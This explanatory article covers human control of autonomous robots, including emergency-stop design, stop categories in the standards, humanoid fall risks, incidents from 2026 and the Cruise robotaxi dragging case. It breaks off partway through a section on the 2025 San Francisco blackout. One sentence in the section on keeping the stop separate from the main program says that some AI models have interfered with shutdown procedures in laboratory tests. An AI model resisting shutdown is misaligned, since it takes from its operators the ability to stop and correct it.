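# Human control of autonomous robots in competitions and public places: off switches, power limits, referees, decision logs and limits on central command

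## What does human control of a group of robots involve?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and moves without a person directing each movement. Groups of these robots now operate within reach of people. Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, play football, run races and fight at events such as the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Others dance in shopping centres, museums and restaurants, and wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. To control such a group, people must be able to limit what the robots may do, stop them when something goes wrong, and work out afterwards what happened.

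### Three modes of control

In a football match between two teams of five humanoid robots, each team might have an engineer at the touchline with a laptop and a handset. How much that engineer is involved in any particular kick depends on the mode of control.

With a human in the loop, a robot must wait for a person to approve a given action before taking it. A robot striker would line up its shot and wait for the engineer to press a key before kicking. The engineer could veto any dangerous kick, but the ball would usually have rolled away before the approval arrived. Approval suits actions that are rare and can wait, such as letting a fallen robot get up while somebody kneels beside it.

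With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The ten robots chase the ball on their own programs, and the engineer acts as supervisor, the person responsible for watching one or more robots and stepping in when necessary. This keeps the game moving, but it makes safety depend on how quickly the supervisor notices trouble and reacts. If the supervisor takes one second to react, a robot running at two metres a second travels two metres in that time.

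In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. Here the engineer steers the striker with the handset, while software inside the robot keeps it balanced. The engineer is then responsible for judging how far the robot is from a photographer behind the goal.

One robot can pass through all three modes in a single match. It plays by itself, falls, waits for approval to stand up, and then walks off while the engineer steers it with a handset. Public shows often use an arrangement between these modes, in which an operator presses a button and the robot runs through a stored dance or sequence of kicks. The operator and the stored program then share control. The operator chooses when the robot starts, and the program determines where its foot goes but may not account for people standing nearby.

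### Five controls and when they act

A mode of control describes a person's place in the decision. It does not guarantee that the person can do anything useful in time. Five further controls bear on that:

- An off switch lets a person halt a robot and bring it to a safe state, such as standing still in balance or lying down without power; it acts just before harm or while harm is happening.
- Limits on force and speed cap how hard and how fast a robot can move near people; someone sets them before any harm, and they still soften the blow if contact occurs.
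- An independent referee is a neutral party with the power to start, stop and penalise robots, and can therefore act before harm (by refusing to start a match), during it (by halting play) and after it (by punishing a team).
- A decision log is a time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, what commands it received, what it chose and what it did; investigators use it after harm.
- A limit on single-system command, meaning control of all the robots in a place by one program, server or operator account, acts before harm, by keeping one mistake or one intruder from moving every robot at once.

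Suppose the striker mistakes the photographer's bag for the ball. The speed limit limits how hard it kicks the bag, and the engineer or the referee may stop a second kick. The engineers can learn later only from the log that the vision software, not the handset, was at fault.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including collision avoidance and the handling of falls. Cybersecurity, standards and social questions received less attention, and key safety standards had not kept up with the technology.

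### What a group, a contest and a crowd add

One robot with an attentive operator is easier to control than a group. Robots in a group get in each other's way. For example, one may fall, another may trip over it, and a third may swerve towards the touchline to avoid them both. A supervisor of ten robots who is looking at the fallen one can't also watch the other nine.

Faults also spread, because robots in one fleet tend to share software, a network and a source of instructions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly separate parts at the same time. A similar but milder problem occurred in Chicago at the end of August 2026, when a cluster of delivery robots blocked a pavement. Their operator, Coco, told reporters that a deployment error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles, in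 *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The blockage inconvenienced joggers, but the same kind of mistake in a fleet of running humanoids would be much more serious.

Competition discourages teams from lowering their robots' top speed for safety, because a team that does so loses the race to the ball unless every other team has to do the same. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an H1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, veered off course and crashed while sprinting at high speed during preparations in Beijing. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes what appears to be the same crash, in which a robot training for a competition slammed into a wall, fell on its back and threw out sparks. The speed that helps a team win also leaves less time for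 anyone to press a stop button. This conflict is the main reason for giving the power to stop play to someone who does not care which team wins.

In public places, robots also encounter people who have no training and never agreed to take part. Unlike the engineers at the football match, a child in a restaurant does not know how far a robot's leg reaches, and the danger may also come from what the robot is carrying. A young child in South Korea suffered second-degree burns after colliding with a serving robot that was carrying hot soup, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). A robot's designers and the restaurant have to assume that some of the people in its path have not learned, as adults do, to keep clear of a waiter with a full tray.

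### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Videos of three robot mishaps at public performances spread widely in 2026. According to news reports, people played a larger part in the mishaps than the videos suggest, because each video seems to show a robot out of control.

#### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot giving a martial arts show at the Urumqi Botanical Garden amusement park kicked a watching boy in the abdomen, and he doubled over in pain. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) that the park had put up no cordon, that nobody was keeping order, and that the park's manager was operating the robot. The claim about the manager matters most for the question of control, but it seems to rest on one witness. 林's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, attributes it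 to the boy's parent, who also complained that staff did not react and that another parent had to supply the evidence.

The family went to the police, and the parent said the boy was fine. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reported that he was not seriously injured and that Hong Kong's legislators were discussing rules for such robots.

The reason the robot kicked at that moment is still unknown. The manager may have pressed the wrong button or steered the robot too close, or a stored routine may have carried it forward into the children. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline (星岛头条), describes the robot advancing as it punched and kicked, then stopping and backing away as soon as it hit the boy. Either an operator's quick reaction or the end of a routine would explain the retreat. The outlet identified the robot as a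 Unitree G1, a smaller model than the H1. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, lists it only as "likely" a G1 and the cause as not established. The park posted a video of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its master, a legendary kung fu teacher, but someone there hung up when journalists from the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily called. The municipal office above the park promised to call them back.

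The Indian broadcaster NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* presented the case as one about liability for autonomous robots, but if the parent is right, a person was controlling the robot.

#### The fall that injured a man

In another Chinese performance, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, fell and thrashed its limbs, striking a man in the nose, which bled heavily. He had tried to grab the robot to keep it from tipping over and appeared to be its operator, according to Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company, raised the possibility of a fracture.

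Chen also offered the only detailed explanation. He wrote that Unitree had used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by rewarding success, to make the robot do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. If he is right, nobody commanded the blow, and the robot hit the man in the face while its recovery program was moving its limbs. His explanation calls for some caution because he works in the same industry as Unitree and was judging from a video. But it fits Futurism's observation that G1s in other videos often, though not always, thrash about after a fall. *فقدان روبوت بشري توازنه خلال عرض في الصين وإصابة أحد الحضور*, a dispatch from Syria's national news agency, SANA, adds no independent confirmation because it relays the technology site TechSpot. It too describes the man only as the presumed operator.

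#### The dance in the restaurant

The third robot danced for diners at a branch of the Chinese hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California. It pounded a table, sending chopsticks and condiments flying, and kept dancing as staff struggled to hold it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that a video of the incident spread in mid-March, a few weeks later.

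Staff said an employee had accidentally started the high-energy routine, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), which cites the Mercury News. In a statement included in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, Haidilao did not mention that mistake. It said employees had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and the tight space affected its movement. The two explanations could both be true. The company denied that the robot had malfunctioned or was out of control. That is defensible in a narrow sense, since the robot was performing a stored dance as designed, but the staff could not make it stop.

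It is unclear why the staff could not stop the robot. Jacobs reports in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one employee held on to it while using her phone, apparently to look for the controls in its companion app. Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, thought that such a robot ought to have an emergency stop and that the staff did not seem to know how to use it, according to HotNews.ro in *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*. It has not been confirmed whether this robot had a physical stop button. HotNews.ro mentions broken plates, while the American reports mention only things knocked over. Jacobs reported no injuries.

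### How serious is the record so far?

Makers of humanoid robots say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in 2026. The three cases above do not contradict this.

A fourth case casts doubt on the makers' statement about serious injuries. In November 2025 a robot performing at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The case drew wide attention only in August 2026, and *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), gives the fullest account. The museum said that the operator, a technology company employee still in training, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. A marketing manager at the operating company confirmed that the robot was a Unitree product.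 Most parents would call that injury serious, but the makers may not have heard of it or may have meant something graver by the word. Their statement covers only what they know, and Chinese experts are still asking for a duty to report such accidents.

The press continues to report less severe cases. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping plaza and knocked down an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising, 中国新闻周刊 reported. In March, a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi Province swung its arms as it approached the audience and hit a boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*. These reports cover events that somebody happened to film or complain about. They cannot yield an injury rate because nobody has counted the performances that went well.

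The number of performances is growing fast. The research firm iiMedia put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park manager, speaking under the pseudonym Huang Nan, told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business, since working the remote control takes little skill. His park uses four regular operators, posts a safety officer at each show and clears the crowd before any large movement. No common standard requires these precautions, and he did not know how much precaution would be enough.

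The robots are also getting heavier, and some now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). A two-legged robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal. Cutting the power to stop a robot can therefore be dangerous. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is examining what happens when humanoids lose their stability, and the panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028, according to Mint.

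## What happens when someone presses a robot's off switch?

A robot's off switch is normally an emergency stop. A person triggers it, and it overrides all other commands and stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it. A safety sensor, rather than a person, triggers a protective stop, for example when a child walks through a light beam in front of a stage. Both stops send a signal to the motors and should leave the robot in a safe state. For most machines that means no movement and no power, but a humanoid may need power to stay on its feet, which makes its off switch much harder to design.

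European law requires an emergency stop on most machines, except where one would not reduce the risk. The new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, keeps that rule. Engineers still regard the emergency stop as a supplement to fences, sensors and other guards, because it helps only after somebody has noticed the danger and reached the button.

### From the button to standstill

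The simplest case is an arm bolted to a factory floor. While the arm runs, current flows through a stop circuit with a pair of closed contacts. When a worker hits the red button, it locks in the pressed position and opens the contacts, which cuts the current and stops the arm. A cut cable or a loose plug also interrupts the current and stops the arm. This causes occasional unnecessary stops, but a broken cable can't leave the worker with a button that does nothing.

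In better circuits, the switch has two contacts, each wired separately to a safety controller, a small computer built and tested only for this job. If one contact sticks, the other still stops the arm, and the controller detects the fault from the mismatch.

The safety controller can then open contactors, which are heavy switches in the motors' supply line, or signal the motor drives, the electronic units that feed current to the motors. With safe torque off (STO), the drive stops producing turning force. With safe stop 1 (SS1), it slows the motor before removing the turning force.

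An unpowered motor still turns if a weight pulls on it. Many robot arms therefore have brakes that springs push shut and electricity holds open. When the power goes off, the brakes close and the arm stays where it is.

The robot arm stays stopped until someone resets it. The worker checks that nobody is within reach, releases the button and confirms the reset at a control panel. Even then the arm should not move, because the reset only allows someone to give a new start command.

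### What the standards require

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. The machine coasts to a halt, or its mechanical brakes stop it.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt and cuts their power once it is still.
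- Category 2 also uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt, but leaves their power on afterwards.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three definitions from an American standard, NFPA 79. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an "uncontrolled stop", which means only that nothing controls the machine while it slows down. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* says that the drive function safe torque off corresponds to category 0 and safe stop 1 to category 1.

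A second standard, ISO 13850, sets out how an emergency stop must behave. ISO (1996) required it to override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing any means of freeing trapped people. ISO (2006) required that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The current edition, from 2015, keeps these principles.

ISO 13850 also requires that an emergency stop be reset before the robot can be restarted. The stop must therefore never reset itself. If it did so after ten seconds, or as soon as a faulty signal cleared, the robot could start moving while somebody knelt beside it to look for the fault. *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual from JVL, notes a related rule for ordinary controls in IEC 60204-1, which gives stop functions priority over the start functions that go with them.

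According to *Stop Categories*, a blog article on machine safety, ISO 13850, IEC 60204-1 and NFPA 79 all rule out using category 2 stops, which leave the motors powered, as emergency stops. The restriction makes sense for a robot arm, since a fault or stray command can still move the arm while its motors have power. But it causes trouble for a standing humanoid, which needs power to stay safe. The same article recommends category 2 for equipment with that need.

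### Stopping by radio

A humanoid playing football can't trail a cable, so the engineer at the touchline needs a wireless stop button. In the obvious design, pressing the button sends the robot a message, but if interference blocks the message, the robot keeps running.

A heartbeat avoids this by working like the closed contacts in the factory button. The handset sends a signal at short, regular intervals, and the robot stops when the signal fails to arrive. The robot therefore stops if someone presses the button, the handset's battery runs flat, the channel is jammed or the engineer walks out of range.

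The robot keeps moving until it has missed enough signals to trigger a stop. Suppose the handset sends a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds, the robot is set to brake after three misses, and its electronics need another 0.05 seconds to act. In the worst case, the engineer presses the button just after a heartbeat, so the third miss comes 0.3 seconds later and braking starts after 0.35 seconds. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 metres before it starts to brake. If the engineer presses the button just before the next heartbeat is due, it travels about 0.38 metres. The robot then travels further while braking.

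Stopping after a single miss would cut the worst case to about 0.23 metres, but the robot would stop far too often. If the radio lost one heartbeat in a hundred at random, a robot that stops after one miss would halt about every ten seconds, and one that waits for three misses in a row about every 28 hours. Real interference tends to come in bursts, for example when thousands of spectators take out their phones, so unwanted stops would be more frequent than calculated here. An organiser annoyed by them will be tempted to allow more misses, and each extra miss adds 15 centimetres to the worst-case distance.

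The signals also need protection, because a network can store old heartbeats and deliver them late, which would make a broken link appear to work. PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol for safety signals, guards against this by numbering the messages, checking them for errors and setting a time limit for each.

An uninterrupted heartbeat signal proves only that the handset and the link are working, so the engineer may still not be watching the robot. A grip that the engineer has to keep squeezing stops the robot if the engineer faints or puts the handset down, but people can squeeze a grip without paying attention.

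### Why cutting the power can topple a legged robot

A factory arm is safe without power because the floor holds it up. A humanoid stays upright on two small feet by constantly adjusting its ankles, knees and hips. Without power, its joints go slack and it collapses. Brakes in every joint would help only a little, because a robot that locked up in mid-stride would still topple.

Walking makes the problem worse, since a walker is always partly falling forwards and catching itself with the next step. Engineers call the place where the foot must land for the robot to come to rest the capture point. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a weight on top of a light leg, the capture point lies ahead of the centre of mass by

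v × √(h/g),

where v is the speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up, the distance is about 0.4 metres. Unless a foot can get there, the robot can't stop without another step or a fall.

A good emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to start a movement. The signal switches control to a fallback controller, a simple, separately checked program that finishes the step, slows the body and brings the robot to its safe state. Braking harder is not always safer, because it can knock the robot over.

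### A certified stop that ends at the robot

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of such a stop existing safety standards can cover. The researchers work for Siemens, which makes industrial safety controllers. They put a Unitree G1, the humanoid model from the Chinese performances, in a 3-by-1.5-metre work area, where it picked up and put down a one-inch cube beside a conveyor. A light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guarded the open side.

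The study defines one safety function. When something interrupts the light curtain or a person presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill and stay there until an operator acknowledges a manual reset. A loss of radio contact must also bring it to a standstill. The motors stay on in this safe state. The robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of obstacles, but the safety case excludes the scanner because neither its reliability nor its independence from other parts had been established.

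The stop signal runs from the light curtain or button to a certified safety controller and then by PROFIsafe radio to the robot. The time each step takes shows where the delay arises:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 0.011 s |
| Safety input registers the signal | 0.004–0.010 s |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 0.015–0.040 s |
| Radio delivers the message | 0.030–0.039 s |
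| Robot's computer receives it | 0.005–0.020 s |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues add up the longest times and get about 1.1 seconds, almost all of which the robot spends coming to rest. Their total assumes the radio is working normally. The system waits up to 0.192 seconds for a message before it treats the link as lost, and with that figure the worst case is about 1.27 seconds.

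The researchers also cut the link on purpose. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve trials. The slowest trial also took longer than the paper's stated worst case of 1.1 seconds. The researchers left the reliability of the other stops to later work, including button presses while the robot walks or handles an object. They also left the measurement of stopping distance at different speeds to later work. They warn that an interrupted robot may leave its load in an uncertain position, which is tolerable for a small cube but not for a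 bowl of hot soup.

The paper's main result is the "fail-passive gap". A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it loses power. In the last step of a standard Siemens emergency stop, two monitored contactors cut the power, and engineers can calculate how rarely these fail. In the humanoid, radio reception and the balancing program replace the contactors. Nobody has established how often that combination fails, and no standard for humanoids covers how to certify it. The software that receives the stop signal runs on the G1's ordinary computer, which does not meet the requirements for safety hardware. The paper therefore claims no certification for the complete system. This admission is more credible because Siemens has an interest in showing that its controllers suit humanoids.

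The stop category is unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the standing halt to category 1. But if the motors keep the robot upright indefinitely, the halt fits the definition of category 2, which the standards apparently do not allow for emergency stops. A robot that sat or lay down and then switched off its motors would fit category 1 better.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

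A humanoid that can stop safely at one moment may be unable to half a second later, when one foot is in the air or an arm is inside a machine. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a program that estimates at each moment whether a stop would succeed. A stop succeeds if the fallback controller brings the robot from its present state to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its limit. A state counts as stoppable if the probability of success is at least as high as a chosen threshold.

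The robot was again a G1, which took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. Thousands of emergency stops would soon have wrecked a real robot, so the researchers ran the stops in simulation. They recorded the robot's joints and position during 40 runs of the real task. During these recordings, an augmented-reality headset overlaid virtual equipment on the real scene, so that a collision with the equipment happened only in the simulation. The researchers also generated 400 simulated runs for separate tests. They then set a simulated robot to a moment from a run, triggered the fallback controller and watched the outcome. They labelled the starting moment safe if the robot reached the standing pose without incident, and unsafe if it fell or hit something.

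A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, was trained on these labels. Each simulated stop gives only a yes or a no, but training pushes the network's output towards the underlying probability. If the fallback controller succeeds from nine out of ten similar states, the best output for those states is 0.9.

Most moments in a run, such as steady walking, are easy, and the network learns little from them. Training therefore began with three runs, added three more in each round, and sampled heavily where the network's errors were largest. After 17 rounds of refinement, the network had learned from 7,339 labelled moments and recognised 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation. A network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced moments recognised 78.3%. Evenly spaced sampling did slightly better, at 89.2%, when it used 12,564 moments from the same number of runs, so targeted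 sampling mainly saves labelling work.

On recordings of five new runs by the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, so it gave false alarms in 30% of safe states. Sun and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable because a missed danger can destroy the robot. That may be right in a factory, but a robot that stopped so often would be useless at a football match, and its team would probably switch the monitor off.

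The test is also less informative about robots in public because it provides much less evidence about stopping a running robot before it falls. The unsafe cases typically arose when the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something during the stop, mostly while it was picking up or putting down the object. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so it moved the arms to their resting pose even when equipment was in the way.

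Raising the floor's friction in the simulation also weakened the monitor, which then recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. On a grippy floor the foot sticks instead of sliding slightly, and the robot tips over the edge of its foot. A humanoid that performs on a rubber mat one day and polished stone the next would need tests on both.

The paper's boldest claim is that a detection rate above 99% meets the demands of SIL 2, a level on an industrial scale for the reliability of safety functions. At its most cautious setting, the network recognised 99.38% of unsafe simulated states (the running text gives 99.73%) but raised false alarms in 38% of the safe ones. The claim goes too far because a safety integrity level applies to the whole function, including failures of its sensors, computers and motors, whereas the 99% only counts a network's correct answers in simulation. Ding and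 colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write more cautiously in their own study that it could reduce the remaining risk but can't by itself support certification.

Sun and colleagues have not yet connected the monitor to the logic that would switch the robot to its fallback controller. Once connected, the monitor should be allowed to trigger a stop early, before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop safely. It should not be allowed to delay a stop that a person has ordered, even if it predicts a fall. The person may have seen something that the robot's sensors missed, and ISO 13850 gives the emergency stop priority over every other function.

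### The car that stopped and then drove on

The best-documented case of a robot failing to stay stopped involves a driverless taxi. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

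The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data as part of an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after it touched the pedestrian, then began to move again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h) and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. She was injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

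The car moved again because its software was built to clear the road after certain collisions. Cruise explained when it recalled the software that the car would either pull over or stay put, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this decision detected only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error made things worse, because the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

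The software never recognised that a person was under the car. The dragging ended because her body interfered with the wheels, and the resulting difference in wheel speeds triggered another stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety analysis based on the commissioned reports.

Cruise had staff in Arizona who could assist its cars remotely, but they connected only when the car was already pulling over. No supervisor can step in within a twentieth of a second, but Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the staff's permission before it moved again, because that was the one decision that could wait. He also criticises the idea behind pulling over. The industry calls a roadside stop a "minimal risk condition", but the term only means that the vehicle has come to a stable halt,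 not that getting there is the safest choice.

Cruise recalled up to 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that pulling over after certain crashes could increase the risk of injury.

Nobody had pressed an emergency stop, so the rule against automatic restarts did not apply to the first halt. If the car had applied that rule after the impact, it would have stayed still and both software errors would have been harmless. But not every stop should hold until a person resets it. A car that did this at each red light would block the road, and one that did it on a railway crossing could get its passengers killed. A more sensible rule is for the car to stay stopped after any suspected contact with a person until somebody has checked.

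The same rule would suit humanoids, because a robot that automatically gets up after a fall can strike someone nearby. This may be how a G1 hit a man in the nose. A robot that has fallen against someone should stay down until a person has checked that it can get up safely.

### Keeping the stop separate from the program

An off switch that works by sending a stop message to the robot's main program is only as reliable as that program. The fault that makes someone press the switch may also stop it from working. If the program has frozen, for example, it won't read the message. Engineers try to keep a machine's stop separate from its ordinary controls to avoid such common-cause failures.

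A program can also run normally while its data about its surroundings is wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software breakdown that contributed to the Cruise accident. The driving system lost track of the pedestrian's position, then used the wrong position to choose the car's next move. A separate circuit that held the brakes after any impact would not have needed her position.

This argument holds even if a robot's program never resists its operators, although some AI models have interfered with shutdown procedures in laboratory tests. A badly placed control, such as the phone app that an employee apparently searched during the Haidilao dance, is reason enough. A stop button in an app works only if the phone, the wireless link and the robot's software are all working and the employee can find the button in time.

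The remedy for the factory arm is to wire the button to the contactors or drives so that the stop signal bypasses the main program. A humanoid can't have quite the same separation, because some program has to keep it from falling over, but that program can be separate from the one that chooses where to walk or when to kick. This fallback controller can run on its own processor and take its own readings from the balance sensors. When the stop signal arrives, a safety circuit would disconnect the main program from the motors and connect the fallback controller. The main program could not delay or reset the stop.

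Neither humanoid study has demonstrated this arrangement. In the Siemens cell, the stop signal reaches software on the same computer as the balance program, which then has to bring the robot to a halt. Ding and colleagues propose moving the receiving software to proper safety hardware. The monitor study uses a fallback program separate from the task program but did not test switching between them during an emergency.

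Separate programs would still share a battery, motors and joints, and a failure in any of these could stop both from working. The last resort is a timer that cuts the power if the robot has not come to rest within, say, two seconds. The robot will then probably fall. In an empty boxing ring that is better than letting it thrash about, but with a child clinging to its leg it could be worse. A second button for cutting the power would leave the choice to the supervisor, who can see the child. But a frightened person could confuse the two buttons, which the rule about a single action is meant to prevent.

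## How can a whole group of robots be stopped safely?

A method for stopping one humanoid may not be enough for ten chasing a ball or a hundred dancing in a square. The stop signal has to reach every robot that should halt, and each one has to stop where it doesn't create a new danger. Freezing on a stage is usually harmless, but people could die if a robot froze in the only exit during a fire.

### Four ways to stop a group

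| Design | Who can trigger it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Button on each robot | Anyone within arm's reach | All the other robots |
| Broadcast stop to all | Whoever holds the transmitter, such as a supervisor or referee | Any robot that does not receive the message |
| Stop for one zone | A supervisor, or a sensor at the edge of the zone | Robots just outside the zone, and robots with a wrong estimate of their own position |
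| Stop on loss of signal | Nobody has to; a supervisor can also cut the signal on purpose | A robot that misbehaves while its signal is good and nobody is watching |

A stop button on the robot's body works without a radio signal, but someone has to get close to a machine that may be kicking to press it. An engineer who needed three seconds for each robot would take half a minute to stop all ten in a football match.

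The button also works only if people are willing to press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator caught the clothing of a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A button open to everyone can also be pressed needlessly, and the sudden halt can injure riders. It therefore makes sense to let anyone stop the robot in front of them, but to let only a few trained people use a button that halts a hundred robots.

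A zone stop halts only the robots near the trouble. If a child climbs onto the left half of a stage, the robots there stop and those on the right carry on. This works only if the system has the correct position of each robot. A map error like the Cruise car's would leave a robot moving inside a stopped zone. A robot whose position is uncertain should therefore stop too. The edge of the zone must also be farther from the trouble than a robot outside the zone can travel before halting.

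### Missed stops and false stops

If each robot independently has a 99.9% chance of receiving a broadcast stop, the chance that all 100 robots in a show receive it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. That leaves roughly a 10% chance that at least one keeps moving. For the ten robots in a football match, that chance is about 1%. To keep it at 1% with 100 robots, each would need a 99.99% chance of receiving the message.

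Sending the message three times helps less when the losses share a cause. A robot behind a steel pillar, or one with a crashed receiver, is likely to miss all three, whereas a robot would miss all three only once in a billion presses if each loss were independent. Each robot should therefore report back that it has stopped, so that the supervisor can see which one has not answered and send somebody to it.

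Making robots stop when they lose the signal avoids the problem of missed stop messages, but it causes more false stops. If each robot stops wrongly once in 1,000 hours, a group of 100 has a false stop every 10 hours on average, and a four-hour show has about a one-in-three chance of at least one. If a false stop halts only the affected robot, it leaves a gap in the dance and may cause a collision. If it halts the whole group, each robot stops about 100 times as often as it would from its own faults alone.

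Radio losses add up in the same way. If a robot that stops after three missed heartbeats makes a false stop about every 28 hours, a group of a hundred will have one about every 17 minutes. Stopping after four misses instead brings the interval for the whole group back to about 28 hours, but each robot then travels further before it starts to brake.

These calculations assume that the robots' faults are independent, but a flat battery in the shared transmitter stops all hundred at once. This is the intended result if standing still is safe for all of them.

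### When stopping everything does harm

If a drone 50 metres up cuts its motors, it hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. It can instead hover until its battery runs low, or land if the ground is clear, but a hundred drones stacked at different heights cannot all descend straight down at once. They have to land in sequence, like the sequenced shutdown of a chemical plant, which Perez distinguishes from the simple stop of an escalator.

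In a shopping centre, a fire alarm that stopped every robot could leave a 90-kilogram humanoid in a doorway. Programming it to walk on by itself after the stop would repeat the Cruise car's mistake. It is better to use two separate commands. The first stops the robots and keeps them still. A supervisor then checks that nobody is touching a robot before giving the second command, which sends it to a parking place. Organisers can also keep robots out of exits and make sure that two people can drag one away.

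The law gives little guidance on any of this. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not specify what counts as a safe state. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

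### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

The most detailed evidence of harm from mass stopping comes from driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators. Three weeks before the filing, Waymo had declined to give the commission the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

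The cars had stopped without anyone ordering them to. Waymo designs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could safely go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

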